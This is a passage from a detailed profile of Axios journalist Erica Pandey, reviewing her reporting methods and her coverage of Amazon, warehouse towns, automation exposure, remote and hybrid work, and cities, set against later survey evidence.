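# Erica Pandey: a career at Axios covering cities, work and the future

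## Education, first reporting jobs and way of working

Erica Pandey is a journalist at Axios, an American news company best known for its email newsletters. She has reported there on China, on Amazon and other large technology companies, and on how people work and where they live. Her most recent confirmed role is weekend host of Axios AM, its daily morning newsletter. Mike Allen, the Axios co-founder who writes the newsletter, gave her that title in the opening line of the Sunday 22 November edition, *AI's 2027 reckoning* (Allen, 2026).

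### Axios and Smart Brevity

Axios began publishing in January 2017. It is headquartered in Washington and has reporters in New York, San Francisco and elsewhere. Axios says it covers general news, politics, business and technology, as well as local news in more than 30 cities. Nearly all of its coverage follows its trademarked house style, Smart Brevity, which uses short items, bold signposts and a stated word count.

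An item on technology companies' earnings in *When darkness falls for trick-or-treaters* (Allen, 2026) is a typical example. Its first two sentences report that the results had frightened Wall Street while offering something to both optimists and pessimists. A line headed "Why it matters" then explains that the results sent mixed signals about the AI boom, so a reader who stops after three sentences has the news and the reason to care about it. A few bullets on Google, Microsoft and Amazon follow, sorted into good news and bad. "By the numbers" gives a single market fact, a third straight weekly loss for the Nasdaq 100 index, and "The bottom line" connects the story to the coming elections. The item is a little over 200 words long.

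Each edition also opens with its word count and reading time. The 31 October 2026 edition was listed at 1,623 words and 6 minutes, and the 22 November edition at 1,968 words and 7½ minutes, so Axios seems to assume that people read roughly 265 words a minute. A reporter can spend two weeks on interviews and have space for only three or four quotations, which is useful context for Pandey's descriptions of how she reports.

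### From New Haven to the news desk

Pandey has a bachelor's degree in English from Yale. Before Axios, she covered local politics for the New Haven Independent, an online news site in Yale's home city. At Axios, she started with breaking news. All of this comes from *Erica Pandey*, a short speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. The biography has no dates, does not specify whether she worked for the Independent as a student or after graduating, and names none of her stories there.

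No reliable source gives the year she joined Axios. The earliest firm date for her at the company is 12 August 2018, when Axios (2018) announced in its Future newsletter that she was leaving her "China focus" on the news desk to cover global e-commerce for the Future team. The biography must be later than that announcement, since it describes her as covering global technology companies and their effect on workers and cities, the job she was moving to.

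The foundation says she covered breaking news, and Axios says she covered China. Both can be true, because many news desk reporters cover the day's events and also have a beat, a subject they follow regularly, which in her case was probably China.

In a 2021 interview, Pandey singled out a story she wrote for Axios about Nepal's position between India and China, before she moved to a business beat. Two Axios pieces from the first half of 2018 fit that description. *The South Asian flash points in India's rivalry with China*, published on 2 March, covers several countries, with Nepal as its main case. *China and India play tug-of-war over Nepal*, published on 10 May, has the same subject in its headline. The subject and timing suggest Pandey's authorship, but it is unconfirmed for either piece.

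The March story still shows what China coverage at Axios looked like while she was on or near that desk. According to the story, the Himalayas used to keep China out of India's neighbourhood but no longer do. Since the 1990s China has put surplus capital into countries that India had treated as its own sphere, and India can't match the scale or speed of the spending. Part of the explanation came from Tom Fingar, a former senior US intelligence official then at Stanford, who said China had huge capacity in cement, steel and construction equipment, and millions of building workers with too little to do at home.

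The story goes into detail on Nepal, whose rivers could generate enormous amounts of hydroelectric power and where China has the means to build the dams. Nepal's new prime minister had just promised to revive a $2.5 billion Chinese-led hydropower project that the previous government, thought to be friendlier to India, had dropped. He had also floated withdrawing Nepali soldiers from the Indian army. The background was 2015, when India cut off supplies to Nepal months after a devastating earthquake and food ran desperately short. India has never acknowledged that this was a blockade. A former Nepali minister of supplies told Axios that India had since made clear it wouldn't happen again, which the story attributes partly to fear of China. On that reading, Nepal had gained from the rivalry because India had to treat it better once it could turn to China.

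That last inference is plausible, but it rests mostly on the word of one former minister, and the story includes no Indian official. Its sources are Fingar and a Brookings Institution scholar, along with a former Nepali prime minister and the former supplies minister. By the standard Pandey set out three years later, the story has experts and officials but lacks people on the ground, because it includes nobody who went without food or fuel in 2015.

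### Why journalism

Her fullest account of her own work is *Erica Pandey of Axios on Returning to Work*, a 48-minute episode of the podcast Distributed released on 22 July 2021. The host, Matt Mullenweg, runs Automattic, a software company whose staff had by then worked without a central office for about 15 years. They mostly discussed remote and hybrid work, including her own views on it, but Mullenweg also asked what had drawn her to reporting.

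Pandey was drawn to journalism because she had never settled on one subject at school. She liked a bit of everything and was unsure what to do until she noticed that journalism would let her "become an expert in a different thing every week", drop it, and come back when she wanted to. She called these subjects "micro passions" and told Distributed that she had written about weddings, surveillance and China, for example. No film had inspired her choice. She said that journalists were the annoying characters in most of what she watched, including *The West Wing*, a television drama about White House staff that she loved and in which reporters mainly turn up to spoil things.

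"Expert" is a generous word for someone who has spent a week on a subject. Mullenweg went on to press her on this, asking more or less how someone who changes subject so often learns enough to write with authority.

### Three levels of source

Pandey's approach was to talk to the right people in the right order, starting at the top. As an example, she told Distributed about a story she had done on how virtual learning affected students with learning disabilities. Education was not her beat, and she didn't claim to know much about it. She imagined having two weeks to work on it.

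She would begin with education professors, who study the question across many schools and can give the big picture. An outsider needs this first, at least to learn what people in the field are debating. Next she would speak to teachers and people who run non-profits in the field, who see fewer cases but know from close up what schools are doing. Last she would speak to students or their families, who live with the problem every day. She said a reporter who has all three views can write authoritatively on any topic.

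The order of the interviews matters because a reporter who began with one struggling family would have a vivid case but no way to tell whether it was typical. If she talks to the professors and teachers first, she knows what to ask the family and can notice when an answer doesn't fit. But the first people she interviews also tend to shape how she sees the subject, so if the professors have overlooked something, she may not think to ask a parent about it.

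Pandey said too many reporters "just talk to the experts and ignore the people", and she wanted to talk to both. For a story on the future of weddings, she found a couple who had held a hybrid one, with some guests in the room and the rest watching online. Friends had told her they could never spend a day cold-calling strangers, but she counted talking to people among her greatest joys.

She is also careful about where she holds these calls. When Mullenweg asked whether a reporter could have a sensitive conversation in a coffee shop, she said absolutely not. Even if nobody can overhear, a source who hears background noise will realise the reporter is in public, and she thought that alone looked bad.

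### When the experts and the public disagree

Mullenweg asked Pandey what she does when experts tell her one thing and people on the ground tell her another. She said she keeps everyone's number and calls them back.

Pandey gave remote work as an example. A researcher who has studied remote teams for years might tell her that it works for everybody, and then a worker might say it is driving them crazy because two roommates are on calls in the same flat, the wi-fi keeps failing, and they feel they have lost their sense of self. Pandey calls the researcher back about the complaint rather than choosing between the two views or simply printing both. In her experience, the expert can usually respond immediately, conceding that remote work might not suit everyone and giving examples that didn't come up in the first call. She told Distributed that her sources end up "almost having conversations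 through you".

This is a good habit, and better than the common practice of quoting one person from each side and leaving the reader to sort it out. A second call to the expert narrows a sweeping claim to one the expert can defend. One unhappy worker is enough to disprove "it works for everybody", but not to show how many others are unhappy, and the expert won't know that either without having counted. The procedure also gives the expert the last word, at least as she told it. She did speak of taking sources back "to each other", which would mean taking the expert's reply to the worker too, but her example stops before that.

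### Waiting for several surveys

Reporters use surveys to measure how common something is, and Pandey was more guarded about these. Mullenweg had pointed out that the press covers a new study heavily and then barely notices when later work overturns it. She agreed that this was a problem and partly blamed Twitter, which she thought had trained people to read headlines. A reporter takes one figure from one study, pastes it at the top and publishes, which she allowed "has its place". She preferred to keep a single study out of the first sentence unless it appeared alongside others, with an exception for something like a major paper in a scientific journal.

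Pandey gave the example of surveys about working preferences, which were numerous and each produced a slightly different number. She likes to wait until a few have the same headline finding and then write about it "in a more qualitative way", presumably by reporting the direction with less emphasis on precise figures. If four or five surveys agree, she said, "maybe it's okay to lean into it a little bit".

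She had followed it earlier in the same conversation. Asked how many people wanted to work from places other than home or the office, she told Distributed that there weren't really studies on that yet because the idea was too new. For hybrid work in general, she said around 60 or 70 percent and attributed the range to different studies. But later she said, without giving a source, that upwards of 40 percent of people "might leave their jobs or are considering leaving", which combines two different survey questions. People speak less carefully than they write, so this says little about her published work, but it does show how easily a speaker can lose track of what a figure measures.

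When Mullenweg remarked that changing a word or two can change a survey's result, Pandey gave an example. People asked whether they like hybrid work may say no, but their answer could be completely different if they were asked whether they would like it if the pandemic weren't keeping them at home. This is also the main problem with counting surveys. Agreement among five surveys protects against a fluke sample or a careless pollster, but not against a flaw they all share. In mid-2021, all surveys of office workers shared one such flaw, because their respondents' only long experience of remote work had come during the pandemic.

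As further safeguards, Pandey said, most newsrooms now have staff who check a study's methods before a reporter uses it, and more newsrooms were running their own surveys, which she expected to continue. Mullenweg had wondered whether the roughly 15 percent who wanted to be fully remote meant they never wanted to see a colleague again. Pandey guessed that they mostly wanted to live beyond commuting distance and would still come in once or twice a year, but she said you couldn't know what they meant without running the survey yourself.

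## Axios Future: automation, Amazon and the places affected

Pandey joined the newsletter, originally called Future of Work, in August 2018, fourteen months after it started. Its founder and editor, Steve LeVine, opened the first issue, on 4 June 2017, by asking "Is this time different?" New jobs had eventually replaced those destroyed by past waves of machinery, and LeVine wanted to know whether robots and AI would break that pattern. He told readers that the question would run through the whole newsletter. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, an optimist who thought the country was short of workers rather than jobs. But he also noted that working-class incomes took about sixty years to settle down after the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines. Over that long a period, a technology can ruin many of the people it displaces even if it works out well in the end.

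Axios launched Future of Work as a weekly, with Walmart as its first sponsor. By August 2018 LeVine had widened it to science, cities, geopolitics and sport, and it was now called Future and came out twice a week. He planned to publish five issues a week from 3 September, and Axios gave him two reporters to help. Kaveh Waddell, just back from a year of reporting in Beirut, took AI and robotics. Pandey took e-commerce, including Amazon and its Chinese counterpart Alibaba, where her earlier China reporting was presumably useful. Her brief also covered those companies' effects on "society, cities, economies and politics", which gave her a reason to write about places from the start.

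### Warehouse towns

On 5 September, two days into the daily schedule, Axios ran her story "Factory town redux". Pandey argued that online retailers had created a new kind of factory town. Places that had lost car plants and steel mills were getting jobs back, this time packing and posting online orders for an average of $12.82 an hour, according to the jobs site Indeed. But the retailers were also investing in machines to do the packing, so these towns could lose their main source of work a second time.

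Her main evidence came from three towns. She reported that two Amazon warehouses employed about 20% of residents in Campbellsville, Kentucky, whose population she gave as 26,000. Walmart and American Eagle distribution centres employed 15% in Ottawa, Kansas, and a Walgreens centre employed 9.5% in Mount Vernon, Illinois. The longer website version, Axios' *E-commerce thriving in America’s shuttered factory towns* (2018), gives the same percentages as shares of the working population. In Campbellsville, a fifth of all residents would be 5,200 people, and a fifth of those who work would be perhaps half that. The website version is much more plausible, because the higher number would mean that about two in five of the town's workers were at Amazon. Even the lower number would make the town very dependent on one company.

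Pandey's sources disagreed about what this meant. Michael Mandel, an economist at the Democratic-leaning Progressive Policy Institute, welcomed e-commerce because he thought it countered the concentration of jobs in cities and on the coasts. Joe Kane of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the boom was mostly in big, wealthy cities. New York, Seattle, Los Angeles and Dallas had added the most e-commerce jobs since 2010, partly because companies wanted small warehouses close to their customers. David Egan, head of logistics research at the property firm CBRE, expected the big rural warehouses to stay because they hold the stock, but thought they would eventually need fewer workers.

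Egan's view is the most worrying one for a town like Campbellsville, because a warehouse can stay open while employing fewer people. Nobody in the story estimated how fast that might happen. In 2018 the threat was still a prediction, and warehouses were hiring very fast. CBRE expected them to add 452,000 workers by the following year. Pandey quoted no warehouse workers, who could have said whether they wanted to keep these jobs.

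Fortune (2025) took up that question seven years later, recalling that Amazon had once stationed an ambulance outside a Pennsylvania warehouse without air-conditioning to treat people for heat exhaustion. Some Amazon teams had also warned that the company might run out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers quit or lost their jobs so quickly. If that's right, robots could spare people some punishing work, and Amazon could shrink its workforce just by not replacing those who leave. That would be gentler than a factory closure, but a town that relies on the warehouse would still end up with fewer jobs.

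### Cities bidding for Amazon

In September 2017 Amazon invited cities to compete for HQ2, a second headquarters with 50,000 jobs paying around $100,000 a year, and 238 places entered. A year later Pandey reported that the entrants had given Amazon valuable information whether or not they won. In a passage reproduced by the blog beSpacific, she compared the bids to a database of the economic prospects of every major American metropolitan area, with details of future plans that many residents didn't know about. Amazon could use it for expansion decisions unrelated to HQ2.

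In November 2018 Amazon split its second headquarters between New York and the Virginia suburbs of Washington. Pandey went to Columbus, Ohio, which Amazon had turned down, and reported in Axios that the finalists from the heartland had never stood a chance. Business people in Columbus kept bringing up Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Wisconsin had promised Foxconn $4.5 billion for 13,000 jobs, or about $346,000 a job, while Virginia would pay Amazon about $22,000 a job, according to Axios' *Shunned by Amazon, the heartland fights to stay relevant* (2018). New York would pay more than Virginia, at $3 billion for 25,000 jobs, or $120,000 a job.

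By 13 February 2019 the New York deal was in trouble, and Pandey wrote the lead story in Axios on the backlash. She thought Amazon might have to give up some of the money or build elsewhere. Adam Kamins, a director at Moody's Analytics, told her he had never seen public opposition on close to that scale make a company reconsider. Pandey also reported support for the deal. A Siena College poll had found that New Yorkers backed HQ2 by a 20-point margin, and the governor, Andrew Cuomo, called it the greatest economic development deal in the state's history. She included Amazon's reply, in which the company forecast more than $27 billion in new tax revenue. Amazon abandoned the New York site the next day.

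This is the most balanced of her Amazon stories, mostly because of the poll. Without the poll, a reader would have assumed that the protesters spoke for the city.

### A quarter of American jobs

On 24 January 2019, while LeVine was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Pandey and Waddell led Axios with a story that tried to map the threat of automation across the country. Drawing on a new Brookings report, they argued that the midwestern counties that had lost most from earlier job-market upheavals would lose most again.

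They wrote that a quarter of American jobs had "a high chance of being wiped out by automation". The share was highest in Indiana and Kentucky, at 29%, and lowest in New York and Maryland, at 20%. In Jerauld County, South Dakota, it reached 53%. The five most exposed states had all voted for Donald Trump in 2016, and the five least exposed for Hillary Clinton. The two reporters expected automation to deepen the anger between city and countryside.

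In *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, a Brookings study, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) counted a job as highly exposed if machines could take over more than 70% of its current tasks. About 36 million jobs, or 25%, met that test. Another 36% had medium exposure and 39% had low exposure. These figures estimate how much of the work machines could do, so "wiped out" is the wrong phrase for the findings. The researchers stressed that machines replace "tasks, not jobs", and thought it unlikely that machines would take over every task in any occupation, even under the most aggressive assumptions.

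A clerk might spend three quarters of the week on data entry and the rest dealing with callers. If software takes over the data entry, the employer might dismiss the clerk or have the clerk deal with more callers. The job's exposure is 75% either way. Predicting which will happen requires knowing about costs, demand and what the employer wants, and the 70% figure includes none of these.

The story's own numbers should have raised doubts about the phrase "wiped out". It ends with a World Economic Forum estimate that retraining the 1.4 million people displaced would cost close to $34 billion. A quarter of all jobs would be about 26 times that many people. The two figures measure different things, but a reader who took the phrase literally could not reconcile them. Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute, whom Pandey and Waddell also quoted, expected "mass redeployment" rather than mass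 unemployment, which is much closer to the report. Muro and colleagues pointed out that job availability had increased slightly as digital technology spread since 1980, although the gains in employment and wages went to the top and bottom of the skill range.

The claim about places is better supported, but the choice of measure makes the gap between states look wider. Muro and colleagues also calculated the average share of tasks that machines could do in each state. Indiana's was 48.7% and New York's 42.4%, and the researchers called the variation between states "relatively narrow". The heartland averaged 47%, against 45% elsewhere. The newsletter's figures of 29% and 20% are further apart because they count only jobs above the 70% threshold. Since a job at 71% counts and one at 69% doesn't, a modest difference in the kind of work people do can move many jobs above the threshold.

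Smaller places differ more than states do. The average worker in Kokomo, an industrial city in Indiana, had a job in which machines could do about 55% of the tasks, compared with 39% in Washington. Pandey and Waddell were right to look below the state level, although Jerauld County has only about 2,000 people and one large employer could account for much of its 53%. Muro and colleagues found that education was decisive among the hundred largest metropolitan areas. Education explains the pattern better than the 2016 vote does, but the newsletter left it out.

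The website version, Axios' *Automation is set to hit the heartland the hardest — again* (2019), also omits an attribution. In the newsletter, Marina Gorbis, head of a forecasting group called the Institute for the Future, warns that machines may encroach even on care of the elderly. The website gives the warning without her name, so it looks like the reporters' own view or a Brookings finding, though Brookings had listed personal care among the more secure kinds of work.

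### Six-figure technology workers

Six months later, Pandey wrote more carefully about exposure to automation. On 15 July 2019 Axios devoted an edition to a new book by Carl Frey, an Oxford researcher who had estimated in 2013, with Michael Osborne, that 47% of American jobs were vulnerable to automation. Pandey wrote about highly paid technology workers. Most of the discussion had been about factories, farms and restaurants, and most retraining was for lower-paid workers, so she thought engineers might be badly prepared. Google had already put a third of its engineers through AI training, and Amazon's new $700 million training programme would include office staff in Seattle as well as warehouse workers.

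She cited Brookings figures for the share of tasks that machines could do: around 40% for programmers and web developers, 52% for computer network architects and 65% for information security analysts. This time she wrote "tasks", as Brookings had. If the figures come from the January report, which seems likely, none of these occupations reaches the 70% threshold for high exposure. But all are well above the 24% average for jobs that require a bachelor's degree, so she had found exceptions to the rule that education protects people. The figures don't justify the stronger claim that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, made to her, that many people on six-figure salaries were "in the bullseye".

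Neither her piece nor the website version, Axios' *The threat to the $100,000-a-year tech worker* (2019), includes an opposing view. Her other source, Susan Lund of the McKinsey Global Institute, agreed with Brynjolfsson that even the most sophisticated technologists would need new skills. The closest to a dissenter was Robert Atkinson, founder of a Washington technology think tank, who argued in Waddell's item in the same edition that the country would lose competitiveness unless it automated faster. But Atkinson was defending automation in general and did not address whether programmers were at risk.

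Pandey could have found a better objection in the January report. Muro and colleagues wrote that automation usually makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and that cheaper output can raise demand enough to create jobs. A programmer who hands 40% of the work to a machine might be in more demand afterwards. Whether that happens depends on how much more software people want to buy, which a count of tasks doesn't measure.

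### A different map for AI

In November 2019 the same Brookings researchers gave Pandey's argument much stronger support. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What jobs are affected by AI?*, compared the wording of AI patents with job descriptions to separate AI from other kinds of automation, and found that better-paid, better-educated workers were the most exposed to it. Axios' *AI is coming for white-collar workers* reported that the highly exposed places now included San Jose, which had been one of the least exposed large cities in January, and Seattle, along with Detroit, Louisville and farming centres such as Salinas in California. Both results can be right, because a robot that packs boxes threatens different people from software that reads contracts, and states such as Indiana could suffer from both. The heartland is more vulnerable than the coast to automation of routine work, but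 this pattern doesn't hold for AI. Both studies came out three years before ChatGPT, so neither can show which places are most exposed to the AI of 2026.

### Cities without the cities beat

Pandey wrote about these places while a colleague, Kim Hart, was Axios's cities correspondent. HBO Max's *Kim Hart*, a profile for the Axios television series, lists Hart in that role and as author of the weekly newsletter Axios Cities. Axios advertised the newsletter as covering the technology and market forces that shape cities, which overlaps a good deal with Pandey's work.

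Pandey found places to write about by following companies. She covered Campbellsville because of Amazon's warehouses and Columbus because of Amazon's headquarters search. She also reported from Bentonville, Arkansas, Walmart's home town, where she visited the company museum and described a 1960s display that included a lotion for hair perms. This approach shows how much a town depends on one employer, but it is less good at showing the rest of the town. The warehouse story gives the share of people in Ottawa, Kansas, who work in distribution centres and almost nothing else about Ottawa.

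She also covered shoppers. In the same edition as the warehouse story, she reported that 26 of the 50 colleagues she had asked had bought something after seeing an ad for it on Instagram. She told readers that almost all of them were in their 20s and 30s and lived in cities, so readers could see that the result described young journalists rather than the public.

### Two days a week, then one author

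LeVine left Axios on 23 August 2019. In his last edition he told readers that Future would go back to two issues a week from September because they had overwhelmingly said they preferred fewer. He also said that Waddell and Pandey would take over. Axios explained on 14 September that Pandey wrote on Wednesdays and Waddell on Saturdays.

When Pandey had an edition of her own, she still wrote about retailers and technology companies, but on subjects less closely tied to jobs. On 25 September she opened with retailers' promises to cut their emissions. She followed that with a report, written with Waddell, on China's progress in AI and quantum computing, and a piece on how much Amazon could learn about customers from its new Alexa devices.

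The arrangement lasted a little over three months. Waddell's final issue came out on 21 December 2019, and he told readers that Pandey would continue in the new year. She probably wrote the editions that followed, such as one on 5 February 2020 about fast-food chains competing for breakfast customers, but that edition doesn't name its author. On 23 February Axios (2020) introduced Bryan Walsh as the author of Future. Walsh, a former senior editor at Time, had written a book on human extinction that LeVine recommended in his own last issue. Axios published the first edition of what Walsh called "the new Axios Future" on 26 February, about eighteen months after Pandey joined and less than three months before she started Axios @Work.

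## Reporting on the workplace and cities during and after the pandemic

Axios had been developing a weekly newsletter about work since late 2019 and brought the launch forward when Covid-19 struck, according to MediaPost's *'Axios' Creates 3 Newsletters*. Axios planned for it to cover diversity, hiring, training and remote teams. Nicholas Johnston, Axios's editor-in-chief, said the pandemic had "amplified" these trends by sending everyone home. Slack, which makes office messaging software, sponsored the launch.

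In the first edition of *Axios @Work*, published on 5 May 2020, Pandey (2020) promised to explore the social, technological and economic trends changing jobs, starting with the pandemic. Citing Brookings, she reported that less than 4% of American employees had worked from home full time before the pandemic and that more than half were doing so by then. She also cited University of Chicago economists who thought people could do only about 37% of American jobs remotely. The 37% and "more than half" figures can't both describe full-time remote work. The higher one may include people who did only some of their work at home, but Pandey didn't comment on the discrepancy.

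Pandey also wrote about the workers missing from the discussion of remote work. She reported that 60 million essential workers had never switched to working from home, and that 37% of Asian and 30% of white workers could work remotely, compared with 20% of Black and 16% of Hispanic workers. She promised to devote the next issue to people on the front lines.

### Eleven months of @Work

On 19 May Axios (2020) led the newsletter with "Never going back to the office". Twitter had told its employees that they could work from home forever, and the payments company Square had followed. Amazon, Facebook and Google had extended remote work by only a few months, but Pandey told readers to expect permanent policies there too. She cited estimates that telework could save firms up to $11,000 per worker a year and workers up to $7,000 each.

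This was thin support for such a sweeping headline. The two permanent policies, at Twitter and Square, came from the same chief executive, Jack Dorsey. The evidence of savings came from a report by Cognizant, a technology services company. Pandey's two sources were the report's author and the person who ran remote work at GitLab, a software company with no offices, and both were unlikely to raise objections.

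The 9 June edition, published during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, was much stronger. Axios (2020) reported that Black adults made up 10% of American college graduates and 8% of professionals, but only 3.2% of executives and senior managers. Four Fortune 500 chief executives, or 0.8%, were Black. Adia Harvey Wingfield, a sociologist who had advised on the study behind these figures, told Pandey that hiring and promotion often depend on personal networks, and that powerful people tend to mentor those who look like them. In the study, 49% of white men said they had access to senior leaders, compared with 34% of Black men, 40% of white women and 30% of Black women.

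The access figures matter most because they bear directly on Wingfield's explanation. The falling shares could partly reflect age. Pandey noted that the number of Black graduates had been rising, so the generation now old enough to run large companies would have had fewer Black graduates.

She also wrote in that edition about unpaid work at home. In a poll for the New York Times, 80% of mothers said they did most of the home-schooling. Nearly half of fathers said they did more of it than their partners, and 3% of mothers agreed.

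On 8 September, Axios (2020) reported that every state had more unemployed people than open jobs. Job postings were down by close to 30% in New York, California, Illinois and Massachusetts, and Jed Kolko, chief economist at the jobs site Indeed, called the downturn more of a big-city recession than a rural one. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics told Pandey that Americans usually move to find work, but this time there was nowhere to go. He expected far fewer jobs for a long time, with a recovery around the middle of the decade.

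His forecast soon looked too gloomy. On 12 June 2021 Axios (2021) reported that employers had 9.3 million openings in April, the most since at least 2000. Millions of people were still out of work, but the shortage of openings in Pandey's story had ended within a year, which nobody she quoted had expected.

Pandey's (2021) lead story in *Axios @Work* on 3 March 2021 reported that well over a million parents had left their jobs during the pandemic because of childcare. In a Care.com survey of human resources departments, 98% said they planned to expand benefits, and 63% were adding childcare benefits. Care.com helps people find carers, and employers can say they have plans without carrying them out. But Pandey also cited AnnElizabeth Konkel, an economist at Indeed, who pointed out that the parents who could ask for flexibility were mostly managers or white-collar staff working remotely. Pandey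 added that low-income parents still had no childcare solution from either government or business. She interviewed a chief executive who had let parents cut their hours, but did not interview any parents.

Two weeks later, Axios published *The case for going back to the office* (2021), which was very probably her work. It argued that staff who stayed at home while colleagues came in would miss promotions. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist, had found in a 2015 study that teleworkers at one Chinese workplace were 13% more productive but half as likely to be promoted. The story named mothers, salespeople, neurodivergent employees and new hires as especially at risk. Bloom suggested that everyone come in on the same days and stay home on the others. For meetings, Jessica Reeder of GitLab suggested that everyone join the video call from their own desk, including people in the office.

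One workplace is little evidence for a general rule, but the argument is sensible. The problem comes from having some people in the office and others at home, so it would disappear at a company where everyone worked remotely.

In the final issue of *Axios @Work*, published on 31 March 2021, Pandey (2021) listed the trends that experts expected next. Most remote workers would keep working remotely at least one day a week, more employees would change jobs, and offices would shrink. Men would probably return to the office sooner and for more days than women, which could widen the pay gap, because 64% of managers thought people working in the office performed better. She told readers that the newsletter was closing to become something "bigger and better on a daily basis".

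### What's Next

The replacement was Axios What's Next, a weekday newsletter on work, cities and transport that began on 14 June 2021. Pandey wrote it with Joann Muller and Bryan Walsh, and Walsh edited it with Scott Rosenberg. It covered a wider range of subjects than her own earlier newsletter. Axios also shared its reporters with *1A*, a public radio programme, where Pandey discussed hybrid work on 13 July in WAMU's *Who Wants A Hybrid Workweek?* (2021).

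The first edition of *Axios What's Next* (Muller, Pandey and Walsh, 2021) opened with Pandey's story on the "great resignation". She warned companies that more than a quarter of their employees might leave. The surveys she cited had found that between 25% and more than 40% of workers were thinking about quitting, which doesn't mean that all of them would quit. The 40% she mentioned on the Distributed podcast a month later was probably the top of this range. The story also included people who had quit, among them a cruise ship worker who had retrained for a data centre and a couple who had started a landscaping business.

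Pandey also continued to cover automation. For a preview of What's Next, she had lunch at a Manhattan dumpling shop with no servers, where customers ordered on a screen and collected their food from a cubby. The founder told her that automation would help restaurants stay open and save kitchen jobs. She contrasted this with Walmart's decision to withdraw its stock-checking robots after finding that human workers were more efficient.

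### Shared office days

Pandey told Mullenweg on Distributed in July 2021 that she thought the best version of hybrid work would have everyone in the office on the same days, such as two a week, and at home on the others. She thought the worst was to let people come and go as they pleased, and that many companies were leaning towards it. An office is useful, she said, because of the people in it, such as managers, friends or someone with an idea at the coffee machine. An employee who commutes to an empty office gets none of that and might leave for another company. She credited the idea to human resources experts, and Bloom had made the same suggestion in March.

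Mullenweg laughed and called the version she thought best the worst of all worlds. Even a few fixed days in the office, he said, force staff to live within commuting distance. They can't move away or spend a couple of weeks working elsewhere, and the company can't hire people who live far from the office. Pandey agreed that someone who wanted to move far away would have to keep "one foot in the door all the time", and said a fully remote company with generous retreats could also work. She thought their opposite answers showed how unsettled the question was.

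He then questioned whether being together had any benefits, since many companies had done extremely well on the stock market while their staff couldn't meet. Pandey, who was in her mid to late twenties and liked the office, said her view might be "warped" by her age. Recent graduates she had interviewed needed mentors and professional networks, which older colleagues with families often already had.

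That answer is stronger than she acknowledged. A company's share price can rise for a year or two while its newest employees learn very little, because people who had already learned the job do most of the work. Her proposal works well for a company whose staff already live nearby, but it doesn't help those who live elsewhere. She had run into this problem at Axios, where she tried to arrange common days but some colleagues wanted to stay home all the time.

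Later evidence supports coordination, especially when teams do it themselves. Gallup's *Hybrid Work* (2026) found that teams that set their hybrid policy together were the most likely to call it fair, although only 11% of employees had that arrangement in May 2025. In related research, Gallup found that 91% thought the policy fair when the team decided the schedule, compared with 73% when leaders did. Teams with a formal plan for hybrid work were 66% more likely to be engaged and 29% less likely to be burned out. Well-run teams are probably more likely to have a plan, so the plan may explain only part of the difference.

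### Hybrid work five years later

On Distributed, Pandey said that 10 or 15% of people were at each extreme, always remote or always in the office, and that most people preferred hybrid work. Two current surveys allow a comparison with what people want and do now. Gallup's covers employees who could do their jobs remotely, while *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) covers full-time employees, including those who could never work from home.

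| | Wanted in 2021, according to Pandey | Wanted in November 2025, Gallup | Actual in August 2026, Gallup | Actual for all full-time employees, year to August 2026, Barrero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 60–70% | 61% | 54% | 26% |
| Fully remote | 10–15% | 33% | 25% | 12% |
| Fully on site | 10–15% | 6% | 21% | 62% |

Pandey was right about hybrid work, which is both the most popular and the most common arrangement among people with a choice. The final @Work forecast has also held up, since 79% of Gallup's group still work remotely at least some of the time. But she underestimated the demand for fully remote work, which is now at least double her figure. This supports Mullenweg's side of the argument, because people who want to be remote all the time gain nothing from well-chosen office days.

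The last column is a corrective to "Never going back to the office". Most full-time employees work on site every day, and many never left. Even so, Barrero and colleagues estimate that Americans worked about 26% of paid days from home in July 2026, and they compare the pandemic's lasting effect to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate. The divide Pandey described in her first edition has also lasted. So far in 2026, people with graduate degrees have worked 33% of their days at home, compared with 19% for people with no more than a high school education.

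### Women, childcare and promotion

In Axios' *What we're watching in 2021* (2021), Pandey wrote that the year would show how much of the pandemic's damage to workplace equality would last. By July she was worried, telling Distributed that about a million mothers had left the workforce and that it was unclear how many would return. In March she had given the figure as over a million parents, so she may have merged the two groups.

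She expected that many couples would decide one parent should work from home, and that in heterosexual couples this would usually be the woman. In a hybrid workplace, these women could be "out of sight, out of mind" and lose raises and promotions. She proposed that employers give parents money for childcare and flexible schedules, and stop treating children as something staff shouldn't mention. Mullenweg thought fully distributed companies had an advantage because nobody needed to attend after-work drinks to get ahead. He added that hybrid companies lose much of the benefit if everyone still has to work nine to five. Pandey agreed that working hours needed rethinking, and repeated the psychologist Adam Grant's question about why school ends at three and work at five.

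*Women in the Workplace 2025*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey and the women's careers non-profit LeanIn.Org, strongly supports her fear about promotions. It found that 37% of women who worked remotely at least three days a week had been promoted in the previous two years, compared with 53% of women who worked mostly on site. For men, the figures were 49% and 54%.

These results also suggest that her explanation was incomplete. If invisibility were the whole problem, men working remotely should have lost about as much as women, but the gap was 5 points for men and 16 for women. The study attributes the difference to a stigma, in which colleagues take a woman's remote work as a sign of weak commitment but give men the benefit of the doubt.

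The gap could have other explanations. In *Remote work's 'hidden penalty'*, an article for Fortune, Hinchliffe (2025) asked whether women who were less interested in promotion might be choosing remote work. In the same study, 80% of women and 86% of men wanted a promotion, which seems too small a difference to explain much of the gap. Seniority could also explain it, because entry-level women are more likely to work remotely and less likely to move up. But Hinchliffe reported that among entry-level remote workers, 25% of women and 44% of men had been promoted, so seniority can't be the main reason. Pandey's warning looks better supported now than it did in 2021, when the evidence came from one Chinese workplace, though none of this proves that working from home reduces women's chances of promotion.

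### The return of superstar cities

On 23 July 2021, the day after the podcast came out, What's Next led with Pandey's story on superstar cities, the large coastal cities that dominate the American economy. Many experts had speculated that remote work would weaken them. In her first @Work edition, Pandey had also raised the possibility that people leaving crowded cities would start to reverse a century of urbanisation, and on 12 June 2021 she wrote that New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Chicago were losing people to smaller places such as Charlotte and Reno. Six weeks later, in Axios' *The return of superstar cities* (2021), she concluded that the big cities were coming back "even stronger".

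Her best evidence was a Brookings analysis of address changes filed with the Postal Service in 2020:

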